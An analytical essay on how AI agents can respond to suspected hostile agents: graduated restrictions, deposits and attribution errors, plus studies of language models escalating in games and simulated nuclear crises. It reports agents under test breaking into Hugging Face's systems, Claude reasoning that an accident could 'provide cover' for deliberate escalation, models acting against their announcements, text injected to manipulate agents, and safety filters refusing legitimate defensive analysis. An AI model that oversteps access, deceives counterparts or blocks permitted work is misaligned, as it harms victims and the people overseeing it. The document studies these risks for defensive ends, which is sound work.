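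Hostile agents can also abuse undo, because a right to reverse deals protects aggressors as well as victims. A dishonest buyer can receive a service, claim that its agent was hijacked and demand the money back. Undo can also let an attacker keep trying without penalty. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the defender only restores everything after each failure, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

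A defender should therefore keep the record of suspicious behaviour outside the part of the system it restores. Chen and colleagues designed Cordon to do this. When it cancels a task, it discards the file changes and queued messages but keeps a record of what happened.

### From slowing an agent down to cutting it off

An operator who suspects an agent can combine these methods into a graduated response. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives examples such as a bank freezing an account after unusual activity, or a website asking for approval when someone logs in from an unfamiliar device. The table lists four steps with illustrative losses. Doing nothing leads to a loss of 1,000 if the agent is hostile.

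| Step | Example of a trigger | Probability of hostility needed | Loss if harmless | Loss if hostile | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Sudden burst of requests | 0.5% | 2 | 600 | Limit expires after an hour |
| Ask for fresh credentials | Requests from a new address | 2.6% | 10 | 300 | Agent passes the check |
| Isolate | Attempt to read files unrelated to its task | 11% | 40 | 50 | Reviewer clears the agent and releases its queued work |
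| Cut off | Confirmed malicious instruction | 76% | 200 | 0 | Owner appeals and agrees new terms |

Each probability comes from comparing a step with the one before it. Compared with slowing the agent down, asking for credentials loses 8 more if the agent is harmless and reduces the loss by 300 if it is hostile, so it is worthwhile when the chance of hostility is above 8/(8 + 300), or 2.6%. As with the bombers that could be recalled, having milder steps available raises the amount of evidence needed for the most severe one. An operator who could only ignore the agent or cut it off should cut it off when the chance of hostility reaches 16.7%.

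These thresholds suit a mediocre monitor like Gosmar and Dahl's. If 1% of agents are hostile, one alert raises the probability that an agent is hostile to about 7%, enough to ask for credentials. A second independent alert raises it to about 37%, which justifies isolating the agent, and a third to about 82%, which justifies cutting it off. The 1% base rate is already above the threshold for slowing an agent down, so the operator should limit the speed of every newcomer until it has a good record.

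Ending a restriction needs as much planning as triggering it. If isolating a harmless agent loses 40 an hour and cutting it off loses 200, five hours of isolation lose as much as cutting it off. An agent isolated on a Friday evening, with nobody to review the case until Monday, is in effect cut off. A speed limit can safely expire by itself, but isolation shouldn't, so somebody must be available to end it.

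Asking for fresh credentials can reveal an impostor who has stolen an old password. It is much less useful against an agent hijacked by a hidden instruction, because that agent still has valid credentials. A sudden demand for credentials may also look like an attempt to steal them, and a careful agent might respond by isolating the one that asked. Agreeing on the form of these checks in advance would make this less likely.

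### Whether machine speed leaves time

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, investigators had to reconstruct 17,600 actions, or about six a minute if spread evenly over a weekend. Most attempts failed, and the defenders had to find the successful ones by connecting thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new paths.

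At that average rate, a person who takes ten minutes to answer an alarm would be 60 actions behind, and further behind during a burst. Software therefore has to take the early steps, and it can act quickly enough because slowing an agent or holding a message takes a tiny fraction of a second. Software can also help people catch up. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents analysed the attack log in hours, work that would usually have taken days.

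Limits on speed and spending also give people more time to respond. Suppose a hostile agent can take 50 with each payment and makes one payment a second. It can take 1,000 in 20 seconds. If the owner allows only 50 an hour, the same theft takes 20 hours, and a person who arrives after two hours can still save about 900. An owner who holds a payment sets the deadline for reviewing it, however fast the other agent can act, whereas the bomber crews of 1980 had to react before the enemy's missiles could land.

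A limit works only on actions that pass through it, so an agent that has found a way around the payment system is not slowed. People also have to review the cases that software puts on hold. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that they may ignore alerts that come too often. If a reviewer approves everything, the hold delays actions without protecting anyone.

### What Hugging Face could and could not reverse

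Hugging Face reported on 16 July that the intruders had reached some of its internal datasets and obtained several of its services' credentials. The company said it had removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, and cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials. It reported no evidence that the intruders had altered its public models or datasets, and said it had checked that the software it distributes was clean. It was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data.

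Unlike most leaked information, a stolen credential becomes worthless once its owner replaces it. Replacing one that wasn't stolen causes only a little inconvenience. If that inconvenience counts as a loss of 1 and leaving a stolen credential in use counts as a loss of 1,000, replacement makes sense at a 0.1% chance of theft. Hugging Face, for example, began replacing credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace theirs. However, new credentials can't undo what an intruder did with the old ones.

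Hugging Face took these steps before it knew who was responsible. In its disclosure, the company said it had not identified the model behind the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to ask for help cancelling credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face could make the repairs without knowing who the attacker was, but it would have needed to know that before punishing the attacker or claiming damages.

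The company could not undo the disclosure of the data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, which appeared to contain security challenges and their solutions, as well as some technical records of search queries. Whoever wrote the challenges can write new ones, which would make the leaked answers less useful, but nobody can replace a customer's past searches.

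An intruder trying to publish private data or destroy files might have done much more damage that rebuilding couldn't repair. The incident also involved no purchases between agents, so it is evidence about restoring machines and credentials, not about escrow or reversing deals.

During the recovery, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. This was a false alarm, since the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and advised other companies to have such a model ready before they need it. It said it was not arguing against safety measures. A request for fresh credentials, instead of an immediate refusal, might have let a known security team continue its work.

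## Posted deposits that punish attackers automatically

A defender that only restores its systems after each attack lets a hostile agent keep trying until it succeeds, so it may also want attackers to lose something by trying. Nuclear powers relied on retaliation by forces that could survive a first strike. For this to deter anyone, four things had to be true:

- The victim knew who had attacked.
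- The attacker had something to lose, such as its cities.
- Something able to punish the attacker survived.
- The attacker knew all this in advance.

Software agents often meet none of these conditions. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) point out in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* that an attacker in a computer network can hide its identity, and that a defender can't safely show how it could retaliate. Cyber weapons mostly exploit flaws that nobody has noticed yet, so demonstrating one would let others repair the flaw. Nor can a defender simply claim to be strong, because if attackers believed such claims, weak defenders would make them too. Even a known attacker may be impossible to punish, since many criminal hackers live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims, as Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

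A posted deposit avoids some of these problems. An agent must hand over money before it can take part, and a published rule takes that money away if the agent attacks. Nobody has to find the attacker's property afterwards or persuade the attacker that punishment is possible. The best-tested example is Ethereum, a blockchain on which computers called validators each deposit at least 32 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for the right to confirm transactions.

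### Validators that contradict themselves

Validators take turns proposing blocks, which are batches of transactions, and vote on which blocks belong in the shared record. Ethereum severely punishes only a few acts, all of which involve a validator contradicting itself:

- proposing two different blocks for the same turn
- casting two different votes for the same checkpoint, a regular marker in the record
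- casting a vote that "surrounds" another of its own votes

Each vote links an earlier checkpoint to a later one. A validator that links checkpoint 2 to 3 and also 1 to 4 has cast a surrounding vote, which could help it support two incompatible versions of history.

Validators sign every message with a secret key, so the two contradictory messages are the proof. Anyone who finds both can pass them to the next proposer, who puts them in a block, where every other validator can check the signatures. Lamport's generals could similarly expose a treacherous commander by comparing two orders he had signed.

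Going offline is not in itself an attack. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, a validator that misses a vote loses at most about what it would have earned by voting. The protocol therefore doesn't need to distinguish hostile offline validators from broken ones.

The penalty applies even if the victim doesn't survive, because the network already holds the money and the remaining validators enforce the rule. Somebody has to notice the contradiction, but eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a technical guide by Benjamin Edgington, says one working detector is enough and volunteers have so far reported offences quickly. Offenders can't withdraw their money for about 36 days.

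But the network has to keep working to punish attackers. A decision becomes final only when validators with two-thirds of the total stake (the money on deposit) vote for it. If validators with more than a third of the stake stop voting, Ethereum gradually drains their deposits until the active validators again hold two-thirds. This protects against mass failure but not against a hostile majority, which could keep evidence of its own offences out of the blocks.

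### Light penalties for one offender and heavy ones for many

A validator that contradicts itself loses 1/4096 of its stake immediately, or about 0.0078 ETH if it deposited 32 ETH. While it waits to leave, it also loses about 0.05 ETH in penalties for missed votes, according to *Beyond the Basics*, a guide by the validator operator Figment. On day 18, it loses a further share of its stake, equal to three times the share of all stake held by validators that offended in the 18 days before or after it did.

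| Share of all stake that offends | Penalty on day 18 | Total loss for a 32 ETH validator |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | Almost nothing | About 0.06 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH | About 1 ETH |
| 5% | 4.8 ETH | About 4.9 ETH |
| One-third or more | All that remains | 32 ETH |

A single validator contradicting itself is probably a mistake and can't do much harm, but thousands doing so at once may be an attack. The penalty reaches the whole stake when one-third of all stake is at fault, because that is the minimum attackers need to make two incompatible histories final. Each history needs votes from two-thirds of the stake, so at least one-third must vote for both. In May 2025, when there were about 1.07 million validators, the attackers would have lost more than 11 million ETH.

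A lone offender used to lose more. Until May 2025, the immediate penalty was 1/32 of the stake, or 1 ETH on a stake of 32 ETH (Modali and Natale, 2025, *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*). The Pectra upgrade lowered the penalty and also let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. A validator with that much staked would have lost 64 ETH for one mistake under the old rule, but now loses 0.5 ETH.

Mistakes account for nearly all the punishments so far. As of January 2026, eth2book.info reported only one known punishment for a deliberate attack. In the other cases, as far as anyone could tell, an operator had run the same validator on two machines, perhaps so that one could take over if the other failed. Both machines then voted, and when their votes differed, the operator looked hostile.

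On 10 September 2025, 39 validators were penalised at once. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) records that Ankr, the company that owned them, had mistakenly started a second copy of them during maintenance. Monitoring staff noticed the first penalties at 13:17 and contacted Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr shut the machines down seven minutes later. Another validator had lost money earlier that day for signing two votes, but the cause was still under investigation. *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), a notice from EthStaker, a community of validator operators, also attributes the event to operator error rather than the software.

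Thirty-nine validators are about 0.004% of the total, so the day-18 penalty was tiny. But if a bug in widely used software made a third of all validators contradict themselves, each could lose its entire deposit, although none was hostile. This risk gives operators good reason to use different software. The number of offenders is also weak evidence of an attack when many of them run the same program.

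### How large the deposit has to be

Let G be what an attacker gains, D what it loses if punished, and q the probability that an attack leads to punishment, which requires somebody to notice the attack and attribute it correctly. An attack doesn't pay if:

q × D > G, or D > G / q

If an attacker stands to gain 100 and the chance of attribution is 50%, the deposit must be more than 200. If the chance is 10%, it must be more than 1,000.

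D is the amount the attacker would lose, which may be much less than it deposited. In April 2023, in the one deliberate attack in Edgington's count, a validator proposed two conflicting blocks to take cryptocurrency from automated traders. American prosecutors later put the takings at about $25 million. Ethereum detected and proved the offence, but at the time a lone offender lost little more than 1 ETH, worth less than $2,000. Even the full 32 ETH deposit would have been worth only about $60,000. Ethereum sets its penalties to protect the shared record, and they were never large enough to protect everything people trade on it.

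A deposit also has to cover everything an agent could steal before anyone stops it. If one deposit of 200 backs ten deals at once, an agent that steals 100 from each still comes out 800 ahead after losing the deposit. The deposit must also stay locked until victims have had time to discover an attack. Otherwise, a seller's agent that quietly copies customer records could withdraw its money months before anyone notices.

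### Destroying the deposit or paying the victim

Ethereum destroys the money it takes from offenders. This may deter attacks, but it leaves M, the cost of a missed threat, unchanged. The firm that pays a stranger 1,000 in advance for translated manuals still loses the whole sum to fraud if the seller's deposit is destroyed, so its threshold for refusing the deal stays at 16.7%.

If the firm instead receives 800 from the deposit, M falls to 200 and the threshold rises to 50%. If the firm can prove the fraud only half the time, it recovers 400 on average, so M is 600 and the threshold is 25%. Like a defensive alliance, the deposit helps the victim without making aggression safer, as long as somebody can tell which side was at fault.

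Paying victims, however, gives people a reason to make false claims. As with escrow, a dishonest buyer may invent a fraud, and an attacker may use a second account to pose as its own victim and get its money back. Ethereum has a similar problem with rewards for reporting offences. Rated Network's *Slashing on Ethereum* explains that these rewards are small because larger ones would encourage false reports.

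A scheme could pay part of the deposit to the victim and destroy the rest. If a seller posts 1,000 and a proven victim gets 800, a seller that uses a second account to pose as its own victim loses 200 each time. The payment should never exceed the victim's loss, or buyers would prefer dishonest sellers.

A deposit large enough to deter an attack may be too small to compensate the victim. A stolen customer list might be worth 100 to the thief but cost the victim 10,000. A deposit of 200 could deter the theft, but it would cover only 2% of the victim's loss if the theft happened anyway.

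### When the defender blames the wrong agent

So far, the deposit condition has assumed that only attackers lose their deposits. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that may fail to notice an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack. The defender sees an unreliable signal and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gains by punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one.

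All three errors have happened. Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence while Stuxnet, a hostile program, wrecked their centrifuges for more than a year. In 1998, the American military attributed a series of break-ins to Iraq, but three teenagers in California and Israel were responsible. In 2018, the Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attack on its voter database that was actually a test commissioned by its Michigan branch.

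In the model, an attacker is deterred only by the *increase* in its chance of punishment that comes from attacking. If w is the chance of being punished without having attacked, the deposit condition becomes:

(q − w) × D > G

With G at 100, q at 50% and w at 10%, the deposit has to be more than 250 instead of 200. At that size, an honest agent loses 25 on average each time it takes part, so it will stay away if an honest deal earns it less than that. If w rises to 40%, the deposit has to be more than 1,000 and honest agents lose 400 on average. No deposit is large enough when guilty and innocent agents are equally likely to be punished.

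Misattribution also lets one attacker's aggression shield another from punishment. Suppose two agents are equally likely to have carried out an attack, and the defender punishes anyone whose chance of guilt is at least 40%, so it punishes both. If one of them becomes four times as aggressive, the chances shift to 80% and 20%, and the other can now attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues give the example of Russian military hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics and used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame, a useful disguise because people already suspected North Korea of so much.

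Better detection can cause more attacks. In an example from Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's 2019 working paper, the defender punishes an agent only if it is at least 75% sure that agent attacked. Attacks by agent A go unnoticed a third of the time and otherwise set off alarm 1. Attacks by agent B are equally likely to go unnoticed, set off alarm 1 or set off alarm 2. Only B sets off alarm 2, so the defender punishes B whenever alarm 2 sounds. It punishes A after alarm 1, since A is then 76% likely to be guilty. A attacks in 80% of its opportunities and B in 50%.

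Now the defender improves its sensors, and the attacks by A that it used to miss set off alarm 2. The chance that B is guilty when alarm 2 sounds falls to 38%, which is too low for the defender to keep punishing B, so B attacks at every opportunity. This makes B a more likely culprit after alarm 1 too, so the defender is no longer sure enough to punish A. Both then attack whenever they can and neither is ever punished, even though the defender now detects every attack by A.

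These results favour rules like Ethereum's, which punish only what signatures can prove. In the model, missing an attack does less damage to deterrence than detecting it and blaming the wrong party. A defender also does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, but the best policy may respond less harshly to ambiguous evidence than the defender would without that commitment. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a magazine article by Baliga and his co-authors, advises governments to respond firmly when they have good information and accept that they can't answer every attack. Automatic forfeiture of a deposit makes such a commitment easy to keep, because the rule takes the money even if nobody has a reason left to retaliate. The possible lack of a reason to retaliate after an attack was a gap in the logic of nuclear deterrence.

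A signature proves which key signed a message, but not who controlled the agent that signed it. If a hijacked agent signs harmful messages, its honest owner loses the deposit and the hijacker loses nothing, so D is zero for the hijacker. A hostile agent could also trick a competitor's agent into breaking the rules. Deposits would give owners a strong reason to protect their agents from hijacking, but they would deter hijackers only if someone could trace the hijackers by other means.

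### Identity, insurance and deposits for AI agents

Most harm between AI agents doesn't leave two contradictory signatures. Deciding whether a translation is poor or an offer misleading takes judgement, so a deposit covering such cases needs a judge, whose mistakes lower q and raise w. Recent proposals therefore combine deposits with ways to identify agents and insure against their mistakes.

Identity is the most developed of these. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which also proposed escrow and reversible deals, suggests linking each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. A court can then order that person or company to pay, even if the agent has no money. In October 2025, Visa introduced a system in which shopping agents sign their requests, so that shops can tell approved agents from unknown programs. The system helps with attribution but doesn't set aside any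 money.

ERC-8004, a technical standard proposed in August 2025, comes closer to Ethereum's own system. It sets up public registers of agents' identities, customer feedback, and independent checks on agents' work. In one kind of check, other parties put up deposits and repeat the agent's task. The registers went live on Ethereum in early 2026, but the standard leaves deposits and penalties to whoever runs the checks. An agent can therefore register without risking any money, and any deposit may belong to the checker rather than the agent.

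Insurance can compensate victims while tying up much less money than deposits. If 1% of agents cause a loss of 1,000 each, an insurer could cover every agent for a premium of 10 each plus expenses, while full deposits would lock up 1,000 per agent. In 2025, the company Armilla began selling insurance against losses from AI errors, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. But liability policies generally exclude harm the insured causes on purpose, so they suit honest owners whose agents make mistakes and are of little use against an owner who sends out an agent to steal.

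Signed identities and insurance are already on the market, but a deposit that an AI agent automatically loses for attacking another agent is still mostly a proposal. No such scheme has a track record comparable to Ethereum's, and Ethereum's case is unusually easy because software can recognise every punishable act. Deposits also favour rich owners. A small firm with an honest agent may not be able to lock up 1,000 for each deal, while a well-funded attacker can treat the same sum as a business expense.

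### Agents that strike back

An owner might instead let its agent retaliate, for example by breaking into the attacker's systems and disabling them. This requires no deposit or judge, and it might stop an ongoing attack. But the agent would have to decide for itself who was responsible, and its mistakes would often harm innocent parties. If 1% of agents are hostile, an agent that struck back after every alert from Gosmar and Dahl's monitor would hit a harmless party about 13 times out of 14.

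Correctly tracing the route of an attack may not be enough to show who is responsible. In the 1998 case, the Americans sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where it found only a room full of servers that the teenagers had used to hide their location. A counterattack after the Hugging Face incident might have damaged OpenAI, which had not ordered the break-in.

Retaliation can also turn one accident into a long feud when both players use tit for tat. If two software agents each strike back within a second, they will have exchanged at least 3,600 blows by the time a person looks at the problem an hour later. An agent that loses a deposit under a published rule has nobody to retaliate against.

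Many agents also have little to lose. An owner can delete an agent and start a copy under a new name in a few seconds, whereas a country can't abandon its cities. The owner loses almost nothing if the original is destroyed, so the threat of destroying it is a weak deterrent. A deposit works better because copying an agent doesn't copy its money. If each copy has to post 200, a hundred copies need 20,000. This still assumes that whoever directs the agents cares about the money, and an agent that is no longer under its owner's control might not.

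Finally, an agent that can damage other systems is dangerous if someone hijacks or tricks it. An attacker could use it against a third party, or fake an attack so that it retaliates against the wrong target. An agent that can only block messages, refuse deals and submit evidence to an outside judge can do much less harm when it is wrong.

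## How language models treat ambiguous threats in simulations

Backups, escrow and deposits reduce what an AI agent can lose to an attack, but they lead the agent to demand more evidence of hostility only if it takes that reduction into account. An agent that retaliates after any sign of hostility will do so even if its owner has made attacks survivable. Researchers have tested how language models react to defections and threats in repeated games and simulated crises, though they designed most of these tests to answer other questions.

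### One defection in ten rounds

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and told them its length. In each round, two cooperators earned 8 points each, two defectors earned 5 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned 10 while the cooperator earned 0. Some opponents were simple programs, including one that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

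GPT-4, the strongest of the five, cooperated once against that program and then defected in all nine remaining rounds. It cooperated throughout with a program that always cooperated. The repeated defection persisted in nearly all the variations the researchers tried, such as renaming the options, changing the cover story or lengthening the game.

GPT-4 may have defected partly to earn more points, and not because it misjudged a threat. Defecting in the last nine rounds earned it 90 points, while cooperating would have earned 72. The program never retaliated, so F, the cost of a false alarm, was minus 18. A player who cared only about points should therefore have defected even if certain that the program was harmless. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how the program would behave, it defected in every round. But points can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 could have earned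 100 from the program that always cooperated and earned only 80.

When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again after a defection. This information lowered p, the probability of hostility, but did not change the threshold, because the payoffs stayed the same. People in laboratory experiments were also more lenient when they knew that moves could go wrong.

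GPT-4 ignored other information that should have mattered. It played the last round like any other, and it didn't adjust when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue, even though that chance helps to determine F in a repeated game. GPT-4 seems to have followed a simple rule of cooperating until the first defection. Lowering M, the cost of a missed threat, would probably not change how an agent with such a rule behaves.

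GPT-4 did respond to payoffs in another game, in which two players do best by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. It kept choosing the option that gave it the higher payoff, and switched when the researchers changed the payoffs. It chose its higher-payoff option even when its partner alternated between the two. It could predict the alternation from the fifth round, but it acted on the prediction only when the researchers made it predict its partner's choice before making its own.

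These models are old, and some later ones track payoffs more closely. According to *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), suitably calibrated models reproduced the overall pattern of human cooperation across a range of games without being told to imitate particular kinds of people. Since people cooperate more under some payoffs than others, the models must have done so too. But a model that is willing to cooperate may not be patient with a partner that has just defected.

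### Simulated nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises in which both sides moved simultaneously, remembered each other's conduct and could say one thing while doing another.

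GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action. It had 30 options, from complete surrender through protests, conventional fighting and nuclear alerts to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of these options but not numbers showing their severity.

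Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The simulation told that model about the accident but showed its rival only the harsher move. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, so a harsh move was ambiguous evidence of intent, much like a defection in a game with errors.

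The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels, as a share of the 14 times it played a side. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of strategic attack or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
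| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser nuclear action that was escalated by an accident.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in about 650 moves. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but seldom in response to a threat. After a nuclear-level action, the rival de-escalated only 25% of the time.

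Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is the scoring. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. Conceding widened that gap. Escalating against a passive rival was therefore advantageous, at least until accidents and battle damage outweighed the gain, so F could again be negative. In that case, as with a predatory motive, protection would not make waiting the better choice.

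The models' reasoning took into account that accidents made their conduct hard to interpret, and they sometimes exploited this. After one accident, Claude reasoned that its rival didn't know the escalation was unintended, which might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear alert. An honest explanation might not have helped much, because on average the models did what they had announced only about 70% of the time, and most of Claude's more severe actions went beyond what it had announced.

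### What a deadline changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline in their story, and the other nine had none but stopped after 40 turns at most. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing in the games without a deadline to a level beyond threatening a strategic attack in the games with one.

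The threshold formula would predict a change in this direction. A state that loses ground early in a long game can win it back, so waiting does little harm. On the last turn the loss is final, which raises M. F also falls, because a state that provokes a harmless rival on the last turn has no later turns of peace to lose. Claude's escalation peaked at about the same level with or without a deadline, but the level without one was so high that it had little room to rise.

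The deadline games also had different storylines, such as a regime fighting for survival, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The comparison suggests that GPT-5.2 responds to what it stands to lose, but it doesn't show that the model would wait longer if its forces were safer.

He suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training that rewards answers people judge harmless, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training. If he is right, the restraint is a general tendency that urgent circumstances can override, and GPT-5.2 might hold back even when waiting is a mistake.

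In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other models because of its restraint. It announced moderate moves and then made them, so its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. A larger nuclear force didn't help, because its rivals didn't expect GPT-5.2 to use it. In one game it reasoned that its "retaliation capacity is intact" and that it would not start a nuclear exchange while conventional responses remained. Schelling hoped that leaders with well-protected missiles would think this way. But a force that can survive a nuclear attack makes it safe to wait for more evidence only when the threat is a nuclear attack, and GPT-5.2 was instead losing territory a little at a time.

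### Roles, rules and wording

In these crises, each model played the leader of a state. One leader was cautious and intellectual, while the other was dramatic, unpredictable and willing to take risks. One side was always the aggressor, and some scenarios included a line saying that its opportunity might not come again, which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. A model that escalates under such instructions may just be playing its assigned role.

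Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. Models also behaved differently in the same scenario. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, whereas Claude and Gemini reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat in a 16-turn game. So the roles didn't fully determine the models' behaviour, but these comparisons can't show how often the models would escalate without those roles.

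The games also can't show whether a model waits longer when its ability to retaliate is more secure, because the two roles differed in other ways too. One state's nuclear forces were highly survivable, while the other's were only moderately survivable and had weaknesses in their command. The state with the more survivable forces also had the cautious leader, the more accurate weapons and the smaller army.

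The sample is also small, at twenty-one games. Each model played itself only once, and newer versions have since replaced all three models. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the crisis.

Sensitivity to wording matters outside experiments too, because deployed agents also work under written instructions. GPT-4 became more forgiving after a remark about mistakes, but not when the chance of another round changed. An operator might therefore make an agent slower to retaliate by telling it, truthfully, how often honest agents send garbled messages. An attacker who can insert text into what the agent reads could use the same method to make it too slow to retaliate.

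The prisoner's dilemma allows only cooperation and defection, which also limits the comparison with deployed agents. A purchasing agent that suspects a seller can ask a question, put the payment on hold or walk away. An agent that defects in the game might have chosen a hold if the game had offered one.

### Planning agents that attack out of fear

Programs that calculate their best move from numerical payoffs aren't affected by how a scenario is worded. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, used such programs to simulate two civilisations in space. In a Hobbesian trap, fear of being attacked leads a party to attack first. The civilisations plan by working through many possible futures, and don't learn from experience as a trained model does. The one with better technology can destroy the other if it is within range. Being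 destroyed counts as a loss of 1, and Kuusela and Roy varied the penalty for attacking, which mainly represents moral reluctance.

In long runs, attacks made up about half of all actions when attacking brought a small gain, and very few when it had a small cost. A further test put a strong civilisation next to a weaker one that might soon overtake it. If attacking was free, the strong one always attacked. If attacking cost 0.1, its choice depended on what it believed about its neighbour:

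- If it assumed that the neighbour acted at random, it attacked more often as overtaking became more likely.
- If it assumed that the neighbour planned ahead and was also reluctant to attack, it never attacked.
- If it thought there was an even chance that the neighbour had no such reluctance, it sometimes attacked, in up to 23% of runs.

That last figure has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points, so the true rate of attacks may be much higher or lower. Still, doubt about a neighbour's motives seems able to make even a reluctant planner strike first. Kuusela and Roy changed what the strong civilisation believed about its neighbour, while its own losses stayed the same.

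The loss from being destroyed was the same in every run of the simulation. Suppose that loss is 1, and that an attacker loses 0.1 but always removes the danger. A civilisation that waits and is destroyed then loses 0.9 more than one that attacks, so M is 0.9, F is 0.1 and the threshold for attacking is 10%, if later losses count as much as present ones. If the victim could rebuild and lost only 0.2, M would be 0.1 and the threshold 50%. Running the simulation with both values would show whether its planners become as patient as the formula implies. Adding retaliation would take more work, because a successful attack in this model destroys its victim at once.

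All the games and simulations so far have only two players, and both know that nobody else is involved. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) considers an agent that can't be sure it has noticed everyone nearby. It has found one other agent and can attack it, collaborate with it or do neither. Somebody it hasn't noticed might punish or reward its choice, or attack the other agent first.

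Dam proves that the best choice in a world of two agents is sure to remain best, regardless of the agent's other beliefs, only while the chance that a stranger acts is below a limit. Without further assumptions, this limit is always under 50%, except where the agent knows that every other choice would destroy it. In one example, the other agent is sure to keep attacking. Striking it gives an expected 2.63 periods of survival out of three, which is 0.72 more than the 1.91 from doing neither. If a stranger acts, doing neither could be better than striking by up to 0.9 periods. The limit is therefore 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or about 44.5%. With 200 later periods, it falls to 3.9% because a stranger has much longer to affect the agent's survival.

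This limit has the same form as the threshold formula, but it applies to the chance that a stranger acts, not the chance that the known agent is hostile. It also doesn't favour patience, since a stranger might attack an agent that did nothing. Dam contains a proof about ideal choices but no evidence of how real programs behave. On an open network, though, where an agent can't list everyone who might respond, an estimate of M that considers only two parties may be badly wrong.

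### A direct test of the threshold

None of these experiments keeps the evidence of hostility the same while changing how much an agent would lose if attacked, whether it could still retaliate, or whether it could take a reversible step. In a direct test, a language model would act for a firm and read a fixed record of another agent's messages. The researchers would state how common hostile agents are and how reliable the firm's monitor is, so that anyone could calculate the probability of hostility, and would then change only the consequences.

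Suppose the probability is 30% and cutting off a harmless agent loses 200. The table shows what a model that responds to payoffs should do.

| Condition | Loss if it waits and the other is hostile | Loss if it responds and the other is hostile | Threshold for cutting off | Best choice at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,300 | 300 | 16.7% | Cut off |
| Armour that always saves 300 | 1,000 | 0 | 16.7% | Cut off |
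| Backups that help only if it waited | 500 | 300 | 50% | Wait |
| Retaliation that recovers 800 if it waited | 500 | 300 | 50% | Wait |
| All losses ten times larger | 13,000 | 3,000 | 16.7% | Cut off |
| Reversible hold available | 1,300 | 300 | 80% | Hold |

In the last row, holding loses 5 if the other agent is harmless and 350 if it is hostile.

The armour case leaves M at 1,000, so a model that becomes calmer in it is reacting only to being told that it has protection. The backup and retaliation cases use identical numbers, so a model that waits in one and attacks in the other is reacting to the wording. A model that becomes more suspicious when every loss is ten times larger is responding to the size of the stakes rather than their ratio.

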